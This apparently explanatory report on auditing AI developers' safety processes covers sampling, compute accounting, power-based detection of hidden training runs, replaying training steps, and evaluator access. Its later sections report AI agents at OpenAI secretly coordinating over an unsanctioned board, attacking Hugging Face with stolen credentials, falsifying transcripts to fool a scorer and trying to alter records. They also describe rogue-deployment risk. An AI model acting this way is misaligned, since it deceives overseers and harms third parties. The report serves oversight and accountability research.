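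Two of the audits used the same model and gave it no special guidance. They found 18 and 14 of these defects, with 9 of them in common, so the overlap formula estimates a total of 28. That is little more than half of the 51 found across all the audits, and the library may contain others. A third audit with the same setup found none, so pairing it with either of the first two would have given no estimate.

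The two audits used the same model and probably missed similar defects. Agents without guidance also looked only for certain kinds of defect. When Momeu and Sen gave the same model a target number of findings, its three audits reported 30, 30 and 22 findings. One of these audits split a single defect into ten findings, which would distort the overlap if the auditor counted them separately.

The method can be more accurate when the inspectors work differently. Dong planted faults in 140 tables of scientific data, then had a fixed set of software checks and an AI auditor inspect them. The software flagged 92 tables and the AI auditor flagged 65, including 45 that the software also flagged. The formula estimates a total of 133 faulty tables, close to the true 140. The estimate was close partly by luck, since the AI auditor caught none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, but the two inspectors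 at least had different weaknesses.

For Corvane, a large estimate of missed defects would be a good reason to keep looking, but a small one would be weak evidence that few remain, especially if both inspectors were copies of the same model.

### Deciding what a defect means

After finding a defect, the auditor has to determine whether it was isolated or systemic. A critical defect also needs an immediate response, whatever the defect rate. If an unreviewed change removed a safety filter, Corvane has to find out which models the change affected and whether customers have them.

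Suppose all six defects in the data team's sample came from a script that accepts dataset updates after 24 hours even if nobody has reviewed them. Because the cause is systemic, the auditor can search the logs for every change the script accepted. She finds 25 among the team's 120 unflagged changes, close to the 24 she estimated from her sample. A team with a 5 percent defect rate would produce six or more defects in a sample of 30 only about 0.3 percent of the time, so she can confidently conclude that the data team's rate was higher than 5 percent.

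The pre-training team's single defect is harder to interpret. An engineer started a run late at night before her colleague had finished the review, and her manager calls it a one-off. That may be true, but if it was the only defect among the team's 660 unflagged changes, the auditor had only a 4.5 percent chance of drawing it. The auditor should ask for evidence that it was isolated, such as a comparison of review times and launch times for every run, and report what she finds next to the estimate from the random sample.

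Corvane should review the 13 unreviewed changes afterwards, but this corrects only the defects she found. She estimates that another 39 remain on the list.

Managers may also suggest drawing another sample. Extending a sample until it passes raises the risk of accepting a bad process, and discarding a failed sample and starting again is worse. If Corvane can demand up to five samples of 59 and keep the first with no defects, a process with a 5 percent defect rate has a 22 percent chance of passing, compared with 4.8 percent for a single sample. A new sample is appropriate after Corvane has fixed the process, but the auditor should draw it only from changes made after the fix and let the earlier result stand.

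### What happens after a failed audit

Bodkin and colleagues set out in advance what a developer has to do after each result of a comprehension audit.

| Status | Consequence | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional pass | The responsible manager has to close the gap by a deadline | Auditors verify the fix in a follow-up limited to that gap |
| Failure | Nobody may release a system that depends on the contribution, even for internal testing, and a senior executive becomes responsible for the fix | Auditors verify the fix |
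| Unable to assess | The same restrictions as a failure | The audit meeting takes place |
| Appeal pending | Existing restrictions stay in place | The review board decides, or auditors verify a fix |

A unit that loses its release authority after repeated or critical failures must also add safeguards. If the failures are systemic, the developer must revise its safety framework and address the causes across its research organization.

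Keeping restrictions in place during an appeal is a good rule, because otherwise a team could appeal simply to get past a launch date. The main weakness is that the limits are enforced by engineering and research leaders, who may themselves want the release, while auditors only monitor whether they do so. Bodkin and colleagues also let the developer's own safety framework define which failures count as severe and how the response escalates, so the developer would set its own penalties. A regulator or accrediting body could set a minimum penalty, such as a suspension after two failures in a year.

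These consequences apply to contributions an auditor has examined, but Corvane's auditor also needs a response to an estimated defect rate. She could require an outside reviewer for every change the data team makes until a new sample passes. For the pre-training team, where the evidence is weak either way, a larger sample next quarter seems more reasonable than a suspension.

### Writing the conclusion

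For the recipe changes, she might write:

> Corvane's change log lists 1,200 safety-relevant changes to training recipes between 1 April and 30 June. We examined all 60 changes that a keyword search flagged and 30 drawn at random from each of three teams. Nobody other than the author had reviewed 13 of these 150 changes before a training run used them. We estimate that this happened in 4.3 percent of the listed changes, and we are 95 percent confident that it happened in no more than 19 percent. We therefore cannot confirm that Corvane met its limit of 5 percent. The data team exceeded that limit. We did not assess the quality of the reviews or look for changes missing from the log. These conclusions apply to the review procedure that Corvane used on 30 June. They expire when Corvane changes that procedure or on 31 December, whichever comes first.

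The estimate alone is below the limit, and a developer would naturally prefer to quote only that. But the auditor doesn't have enough evidence to pass the whole process, so it reports "cannot confirm", which doesn't mean that the process failed. Mandap and colleagues keep a similar category of insufficient evidence for documents that trigger no alert, since the lack of an alert doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

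Auditors set the conclusion's expiry date by judgement, since no formula gives how many months a sample remains informative. It matters more that the conclusion expires early if the procedure changes, because a sample from one version is little evidence about the next.

If an AI system did some of the inspection, the report should also name the model and give its instructions and measured error rates. In one of Dong's tests, adding a single sentence to an AI auditor's instructions raised the number of defective programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. A reader comparing two quarterly reports without knowing about such a change could easily conclude that the developer's work had become much worse.

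## Training runs and models missing from the auditor's list

Corvane's auditor can only draw conclusions about items on her lists. She examined all 8 large training runs in the company's register, but if there was a ninth that nobody registered, she could not have selected it. A larger sample wouldn't have helped, because she draws every item from the same list, called the sampling frame.

If she knows how many items are missing, she can calculate how much they weaken her conclusions. Suppose Corvane's log lists 200,000 agent transcripts, but another 20,000 sessions ran on a platform with a separate log. A clean sample of 59 listed transcripts gives an upper bound of 5 percent for the listed ones, but all 20,000 of the others could be defective, so the rate among all 220,000 could be as high as 13.6 percent. Even if she read every listed transcript and found nothing wrong, the rate could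 still be 9.1 percent. In general, if a share *m* of the population is missing and *U* is the upper bound for the listed items, the upper bound for the whole population is

(1 − m) × U + m

This assumes the worst about the missing items, which is often realistic for training runs. At Corvane, the safety team learns of new runs from the register, so an unregistered run has probably not had a risk assessment either.

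### Forgotten items and hidden ones

Many gaps in the list are unintentional. A researcher starts an experiment too small to need registering, gets good results and keeps extending it until it is large. An engineer fine-tunes a model (trains it a little further) for one customer and thinks of this as customer support. Employees use an unreleased model for months, and nobody records it as a deployment. A contractor trains a model on its own cloud account, and Corvane sees only an invoice. Brundage and colleagues also mention preview versions for partners, models that a company has moved to a customer's data centre, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. They warn that an auditor may correctly find the flagship product well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere.

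Someone may also leave a run off the register on purpose, which looks the same to an auditor as forgetting it. According to Brundage and colleagues, a company that can't account for its computing power may not understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditor. Corvane's auditor should report the missing run in either case, then find out why it was missing. Corvane can make registration automatic if people forgot the run, but a deliberate omission gives the auditor reason to doubt the company's other records.

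### Working backwards to the register

Just as financial auditors look for unrecorded sales in shipping documents, Corvane's auditor can look for unregistered runs and models in the traces they leave. She takes a trace and tries to match it to a registered item.

| Trace | What she asks | What the check assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log, which records the jobs that ran on each chip | Does each large job belong to a registered run? | All of Corvane's chips get their jobs from this scheduler |
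| Stored model files | Did each file come from a registered run? | She can see all the storage, and staff keep the files long enough |
| Cloud and hardware bills | Do the registered runs explain the chip time Corvane paid for? | She has the bills from every supplier |
| Log of requests to models | Does each model in use have a registered deployment? | All requests go through the system that keeps the log |
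| Contractors' invoices | Did any contractor train or alter a model? | The invoices describe the work in enough detail |

The best evidence of a missing run comes from outside the team that keeps the register. If the same script writes both the register and the scheduler log, a fault in the script can leave a run out of both. A cloud provider's bill is better evidence because the provider has a financial reason to count every hour.

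Good records make the tracing much faster. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers link each released model to its training configuration, data, evaluations and the approval to start large-scale training. With these links, software could check every stored model file against the register, and the auditor would only have to investigate the files that didn't match.

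When she has to trace items by hand, she should sample chip-hours rather than jobs. Suppose an unregistered run used 3 percent of Corvane's chip-hours in a quarter but was only one of 50,000 jobs. If she draws 99 jobs at random, she has a 0.2 percent chance of including it. If she instead draws 99 chip-hours at random and looks up which job used each one, her chance is 95 percent. This method is most likely to find large runs, which are the ones she most wants to find. It works poorly for small fine-tuned variants, and the stored files are a better place to start looking for those.

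### Compute accounting

Compute accounting extends this idea to all of a developer's chips. The auditor adds up the computing power that was available, subtracts the amount used for registered work, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a training run that should have been on the list. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as a way to verify a negative claim, such as a developer's statement that it hasn't trained any model above a certain size.

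Suppose Corvane has 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Over 90 days they provide 216 million chip-hours. Registered training runs account for 61 percent of this time, serving models to users for 27 percent, and chips that were idle or under repair for 9 percent. The remaining 3 percent, about 6.5 million chip-hours, is unexplained.

To convert this into a possible training run, the auditor needs to know how fast the chips work. She assumes that each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and that training uses 40 percent of that capacity. The unexplained time is equivalent to 3,000 chips running for the whole 90 days, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is

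3,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The unexplained chip time could have supported a training run at 93 percent of the EU threshold, or 9 percent of the Californian one. To rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations within the quarter, the auditor has to explain about 68 percent of the chip time, and to rule out a run of 10²⁵ she has to explain almost 97 percent.

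The result is too close to the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations to be reassuring. If training could use 43 percent of capacity instead of 40, the total would pass the threshold. With chips three times as fast, it would be 2.8 × 10²⁵. Runs can also last longer than a quarter, and 3 percent of Corvane's chips would provide 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Both laws count all of a model's training, so even a small unexplained amount of computation could have taken an existing model over a threshold.

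An unexplained remainder doesn't prove that an unregistered run took place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests requesting clarification and conducting a focused investigation before doing anything as costly as pausing the chips. At Corvane, the auditor would probably begin by asking which teams had used the 3,000 chips.

### How much work the registered runs explain

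The example assumed that registered training explained 61 percent of the chip time. In practice this figure is the hardest to establish, because a register may list how many operations a run needed but not how efficiently the chips performed them. Baker and colleagues write in a working paper, which is not peer reviewed, that utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the work and the hardware. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) cites six months of records from 155,410 graphics chips at Alibaba, where high demand for chips did not ensure effective use.

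If one of Corvane's runs needed 10²⁶ operations and achieved 40 percent utilisation, it would take 69 million chip-hours. An auditor who assumed that a competent team would reach 50 percent would expect it to take 56 million. The difference is 6 percent of all the chip time in the quarter, enough for another run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Corvane would appear to have hidden a run twice the size of the EU threshold, when its engineers had only been less efficient than the auditor expected. If she assumed 40 percent and they had reached 50, she would overlook the same amount of chip time.

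Counting operations has a similar problem, because chips often save memory during training by repeating calculations instead of storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A third of the work would appear unexplained even though the declaration was honest.

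Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chips.

| What the auditor compares | How she credits registered work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Active chip-hours | She divides the registered operations by the number that an efficiently used chip performs in an hour | Estimating the best achievable efficiency |
| Operations, estimated from power use | She multiplies the registered operations by an allowance for repeated calculations | The same power can support different numbers of operations |
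| Patterns in power use or data traffic | She credits the hours in which the pattern matches registered work | Knowing what pattern each kind of work should produce |

All three rely on working sensors and separate verification of the registered work. They also cover only the data centres the auditor knows about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared groups of chips as a task of its own. For Corvane, undeclared chips would include any a contractor rented under its own name.

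### What power measurements add

Power meters can help auditors find unlisted training runs because someone outside the company can install and read them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports 23.4 hours of measurements of the electric current that a graphics chip drew while idle, training or running a finished model. Software that had learned the pattern of permitted work, meaning everything except training, flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short periods of training.

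When the software monitored the current continuously, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is weak evidence of the true rate, but at that rate a single monitor would raise about 245 false alarms in a quarter, which an auditor would need some way to handle. The software also needs a clean recording of permitted work to learn from. If any training took place during that recording, the software can treat it as normal and later miss it without any sign of a problem.

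The evidence that training can be detected from a whole data centre's power use comes from simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rhythm that training produces when thousands of chips repeat the same step at the same time. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 percent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, which is a modest requirement, but readings from a real data centre may be noisier than simulated ones.

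An auditor who detects that chips were training still doesn't know which model they trained. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explicitly assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran. A power meter can't confirm the second assumption, so the auditor needs a way to check the training itself.

### Inspecting random chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a method for finding unlisted training runs, and later researchers have built on it. At random moments, software built into each chip would save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep the copy, and the chip would record a short digital fingerprint of it. An inspector would later choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints. The developer would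 then have to show which training run had produced each one.

The number of chips to inspect follows from the zero-defect rule, with an allowance for chips that worked on the run but happened not to save a copy:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × t)))

Here *C* is the detection probability, *q* is the share of chips that worked on the run, *f* is the average number of copies a chip saves per day and *t* is the number of days. If 3 percent of Corvane's chips worked on an unregistered run for 30 days, and each saved a copy every ten days on average, 95 percent of those chips would hold at least one copy. A chip drawn at random would then have a 2.85 percent chance of holding evidence of the run, and inspecting 104 chips would give a 95 percent chance of finding some.

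A slower run of similar size is harder to find. Shavit considers one of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which 314 fully used chips could complete in a year. If the owner had 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to make 771 inspections a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the run within 30 days of its end. Strictly, this estimate requires the run to reach twice that size, because copies from before it passes the limit don't show a violation. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so 771 inspections would be less than one person's work. An owner of 10 million chips would need about 77,000 inspections a year, because the same run would occupy one-hundredth the share of the chips.

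The calculation depends on a separate list of Corvane's chips, because an inspector can't sample a chip she doesn't know the company has. Shavit therefore wants governments to track advanced chips from the factory to each owner, which seemed feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make them in 2023.

The chips also need the right security features, and many already sold in 2023 lacked them. Some chips would have to be exempt until inspectors had a reliable way to tell AI training from other work, such as climate modelling. The inspectors' conclusions would cover only the chips the developer let them monitor.

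### Recomputing parts of a run

Once the developer has named a run, the inspector has to check that it took place as described. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. The result might also be inconclusive because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honestly conducted runs with different random starting points produce different but equally valid models.

Short segments are easier to check. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. The inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one with the same data in the same order, and compares her result with the later one. Small differences are normal because computers round their results and don't always add numbers in the same order. Shavit took this method from earlier research on proving who had trained a model, but acknowledged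 that nobody had yet found a provably secure version for audits.

An auditor who checks only a few segments can easily miss a rare problem. *ReplayAudit* calculates that if 10 of a run's 200 steps are wrong, checking 10 random steps has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to check 51 steps. Checking a step can require computing more than one, because the auditor has to start from the last checkpoint and repeat everything up to the step she selected.

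Recomputing a registered training run can't reveal an unregistered one. It helps auditors check whether the list is complete only through compute accounting, because if the registered runs did the work Corvane attributes to them, less computing power is left for anything else.

### What researchers have demonstrated

By November 2026, researchers had shown that exact recomputation works for fairly small models. The experiments in *ReplayAudit* reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), using a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and leaves most of the model unchanged. The auditor needs access to the model, the checkpoints and the data, as well as the sealed records that the method relies on.

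*ReplayAudit* also tested whether an auditor could save time by focusing on steps with unusual measurements. This cut the median audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two cases where training used the wrong learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Skipped updates mostly looked normal, and when none of them stood out, the audit took 38 percent longer than one with purely random selection. The sample sizes came from experiments in which the researchers already knew which steps were wrong. A real auditor wouldn't know this and so couldn't count on the same savings.

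Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went further and designed the full training run of a 1.61-billion-parameter model to be auditable from the start. Anyone can recompute any step on a single ordinary machine, even with a different type of chip, and should get exactly the same result. The results should match because their software makes every chip add numbers in the same order, which slows the computation somewhat. They published the training data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Repeating the whole run on one machine is still infeasible, so they want many volunteers to check a few steps each. The work comes from Gensyn, which developed the software.

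A third approach replaces most of the recomputation with quick tests of how the model behaves during training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combined such tests with occasional recomputation on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters and reported little extra work for the developer.

All of these runs were far smaller than those the legal thresholds are meant to catch. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact recomputation as difficult to deploy in training systems optimised for speed. Cryptographic proofs would let a developer prove its calculations without revealing them, but the paper describes them as still requiring too much computation for routine large-scale use. Its method instead allows small differences within a range set by experiment.

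Some of the proposed checks require the developer to finalize the training data or put it in a random order before training begins. Corvane couldn't do either for reinforcement learning, where the model often produces its own data during training. Neither Shavit nor Baker and colleagues fully solve this problem.

### Whether auditors can use these methods yet

An auditor can already trace records back to a register if the developer gives her access to its logs, bills and storage. The other methods are less ready. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the two highest of their four assurance levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, which rely on compute accounting. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 not yet feasible. At the lower levels, they expected auditors to take claims about computing use largely on trust.

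Better accounting would solve only part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that an employee can disable a safety feature or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick without using much computing power. For such cases, they propose rewarding whistleblowers.

In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and estimated the time needed at less than a year. That now looks too optimistic, at least for frontier developers, because the power studies from late 2026 are still simulations or short recordings.

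Brundage and colleagues urged the leading companies to pilot AAL-3 and later AAL-4, but no company appears to have published a pilot since. The closest development is that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised access to embedded evaluators. Bodkin and colleagues compare this access to what their own proposed pilot would need. If it includes scheduler logs and storage, the evaluators could match chip time against the companies' registers without new hardware and publish the share they couldn't explain.

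## Records that are withheld, unreliable or not understood

Even with a complete list to sample from, the auditor may learn little from the records she draws. The company may withhold a record, the record may be false, or the people who approved the decision it documents may not have understood what they were approving.

### What the auditor can see and publish

Developers have some good reasons to withhold records. A training recipe is valuable to competitors, and a transcript may contain a customer's data or a working cyberattack. An auditor can often do without the sensitive part. To check whether someone reviewed a recipe change before its first use, Corvane's auditor needs only names and times, so the company can black out the recipe itself. But if it blacks out the test score on an approval, she can't tell whether the model passed.

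Readers of an audit usually see less than the auditor did. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report. Its reviewers tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence, so readers can tell which ones they have to take on trust.

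METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers or acts). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast development was moving.

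METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report, which did not need their approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

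METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls its pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date, but says METR didn't design it to provide robust accountability. Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

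The most worrying term let a company leave the pilot unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore withdraw after reading a private report it disliked. If a future edition covers only three companies, readers won't know whether a fourth took part and left. Publishing the list of participants at the start would fix this. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and one reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

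A process auditor would also need to choose records herself, because an accurate description of a monitoring system doesn't show how often staff ignored its alerts. METR could test the models directly, but for internal monitoring it used what the companies shared, public documents and a red-teaming exercise (a deliberate attempt to defeat safeguards) at Anthropic.

### Bounding a result when records are missing

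Suppose Corvane's auditor draws 60 recipe changes at random. Corvane produces records for 54, all in order, and none for the other 6. The defect rate in the sample is 0 percent if someone reviewed all 6 properly and 10 percent if nobody reviewed any of them.

The upper bound depends on what she assumes about the six missing records. If they are like the others, she has a clean sample of 54, and the bound at 95 percent confidence is 5.4 percent. If all six are defective, she has 6 defects among 60 items, and the bound is 18.8 percent. The table gives both bounds for different numbers of missing records, again as an illustration.

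| Records missing from a sample of 60 | Possible defect rate in the sample | Upper bound if missing items are like the rest | Upper bound if all missing items are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0–1.7% | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 0–5% | 5.1% | 12.4% |
| 6 | 0–10% | 5.4% | 18.8% |
| 12 | 0–20% | 6.1% | 30.4% |

She can't determine from the 54 complete records which bound is right. The lower one is probably too low, because people who skip a review in a hurry are also likely to skip the paperwork. In the worst case, a single missing record pushes the bound above Corvane's limit of 5 percent.

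Corvane might offer six replacements with complete records. The auditor would then have 60 clean items and a bound of 4.9 percent, but only for changes that have records. Counting how many of the 1,200 changes have no record would be more useful, and software can do it quickly. If 120 have none, or 10 percent, the worst case is that all of those are defective along with 5.4 percent of the rest, for a total of 14.9 percent. This is about four points lower than before, because she no longer has to allow for missing records being more common on the whole list than in her sample.

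She can also look for other evidence about the six, such as messages between the author and the reviewer. If she confirms that three of the reviews took place on time, the worst-case bound falls from 18.8 to 12.4 percent.

### Qualified opinions and adverse inferences

The international standard ISA 705 and the PCAOB's AS 3105 set out how financial auditors report that they couldn't get enough evidence. The opinion depends on whether the auditor found a problem or lacked evidence, and on how much of the accounts is affected.

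| | Important but limited in extent | Important and widespread |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion: the accounts are fair except for the stated problem | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not fair |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: the accounts are fair except for possible errors in the stated area | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

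If a few recipe records were missing at Corvane, the auditor might qualify her conclusion about recipe changes but not her conclusion about training runs. If Corvane refused to show her any stage-gate approvals, she should decline to give an overall opinion, because the approvals are central to the process.

Both standards are stricter when the client causes the gap. Under AS 3105, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client significantly restricts her work. Under ISA 705, she should ask management to remove the restriction and, if it refuses, inform the people who oversee management. If she can't get the evidence another way and the possible effects of not having it are widespread, she should resign where that is practicable and lawful. Otherwise, she should disclaim an opinion. AI auditors could adopt these rules, but they would have to disclaim often at first because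 developers now routinely restrict what outsiders can examine.

In some court cases, if one side fails to produce evidence it controls, the judge or jury may draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the evidence would have hurt that side. Neither auditing standard allows an adverse opinion on that basis, because the auditor would be stating that the accounts are wrong and needs evidence for that. The PCAOB's sampling rule comes closer to an adverse inference, since under it the auditor ordinarily counts an item they can't examine as a deviation.

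Corvane's auditor can treat the two kinds of missing record differently. If Corvane should have kept a record but didn't, she counts a documentation defect. If the record exists but Corvane won't show it to her, she reports the item as unexamined, gives Corvane's reason and publishes a worst-case bound that counts the item as defective. Corvane therefore can't improve its result by hiding a defective record, and withholding a good one makes its result worse.

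### Inspecting the transcripts of an attack

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine what the agents had done, over three visits totalling six days. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

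By the end of the first visit, OpenAI had provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internet addresses. The investigators couldn't tell how much was missing, so they checked the transcripts against an independent record, the message board. They drew 100 messages at random and found 15 that concerned the attack, but could match only 3 of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI later matched 6 of the 15. It also repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity.

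For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search, which found 1,196 test transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. Together with the earlier set, and allowing for overlap, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. They drew another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, linked another 6 to an agent in the set, and could not explain the remaining one.

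METR concluded that the agents in its set produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of it. The random sample of 100 messages mostly supports these estimates. The investigators couldn't explain 1 message, so the share from agents outside the set is at most 4.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They couldn't find the exact source of 7, so the transcripts could be missing up to 12.7 percent of the activity. Both limits apply only to the main board, and the agents also communicated elsewhere.

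This is the same method as tracing stored model files back to a register of training runs. It also let the investigators report a specific gap, after which OpenAI provided the larger set.

### Records that agents had falsified

The agents had deliberately falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or more than 7 percent. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts, and they wanted it to accept answers they had obtained by cheating.

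The falsifications METR found were all small tests and easy to spot. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, but it can't rule them out because a good falsification would be hard to detect. It expects the true share to be somewhat higher than 7 percent, since its automated search missed some cases the investigators knew about. The figure also comes from agents that were trying to fool a scorer, so it doesn't indicate how often ordinary transcripts are false.

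Even a modest share of false records limits what a sample can show. Suppose 7.4 percent of Corvane's transcripts were false and the auditor couldn't tell which. If she found no defects in 60 transcripts, at most 4.9 percent would have visible defects, but another 7.4 percent might have hidden ones. The upper bound on the total with defects would be 12.3 percent, and it couldn't fall below 7.4 percent even if she read every transcript. She needs a second record that the agents can't alter, such as a network log on a separate system.

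The message board was an imperfect second record because some agents had gained administrator rights over its host system before OpenAI copied the messages. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no attempt that succeeded. They think such changes are unlikely to have materially affected their copy.

### Using an AI model to inspect other models

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so three people couldn't read them in six days. The investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the analysis. These agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages. METR values the computing, which OpenAI provided free, at about $400,000. That is about $300 per transcript, although the $400,000 also covered work on the messages.

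The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

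Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis also created a conflict of interest, because about 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident ran on the same model. METR didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. METR believes a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but says an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

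An auditor in this position could have a model from another company repeat part of the analysis. Both models might still miss the same things, so people should also read a random selection of passages that neither model flagged. The investigators read some randomly selected passages, but their agents had picked out most of what they read.

### The dispute over access

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates. The questions included which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The investigation therefore revealed a lot about the agents but very little about whether OpenAI had followed its safety process.

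The day before that agreement, METR described the access that a thorough investigation needs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares that with the access the investigators got.

| What METR wanted | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
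| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the events | Most of the relevant activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

Critics said the team was too small and the scope too narrow, particularly because the agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. They also objected to OpenAI's right to remove any non-public information from the report, and some argued that nobody should call such a report independent. One suggested METR should have asked for the earlier records and publicly withdrawn if OpenAI refused.

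Others replied that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when their access proved insufficient. METR took no payment and kept the right to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two organizations couldn't agree on how to describe. It reported that OpenAI had not, except where noted. METR admits that not wanting to discourage other companies from calling in investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

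The critics are right about the scope, and an auditor whose future access depends on the company isn't fully independent. But if METR had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. It seems better to publish the findings and list the excluded questions, as a financial auditor does in a qualified opinion. Companies could make the findings more credible by agreeing in advance to let the investigator decide which records are relevant, and to redact only for listed reasons such as security or personal data.

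### How much people review code that AI writes

Complete and accurate records can still document a review in which nobody learned much. Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged (accepted) pull requests.

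By the last quarter, 17 percent of pull requests had traces of AI use, such as a coding tool's signature or an agent's account name. This is a minimum, because many ways of using AI leave no traces. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to 17,700.

| Measure | Early 2024 | Late 2025 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests without detected AI use that another person reviewed | About 80% | About 80% |
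| Pull requests from very high-volume accounts that another person reviewed | About 50% | Below 30% at the lowest |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, no detected AI use | 4.0 | 1.8 by June 2026 |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, detected AI use | – | 1.4 by June 2026 |

The high-volume accounts are the 42 that used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. Their share of merged pull requests rose from about 5 to 15 percent. Changes in which repositories were active explain part of the fall in their review rate, since the median was 40 percent in a fixed set of active repositories.

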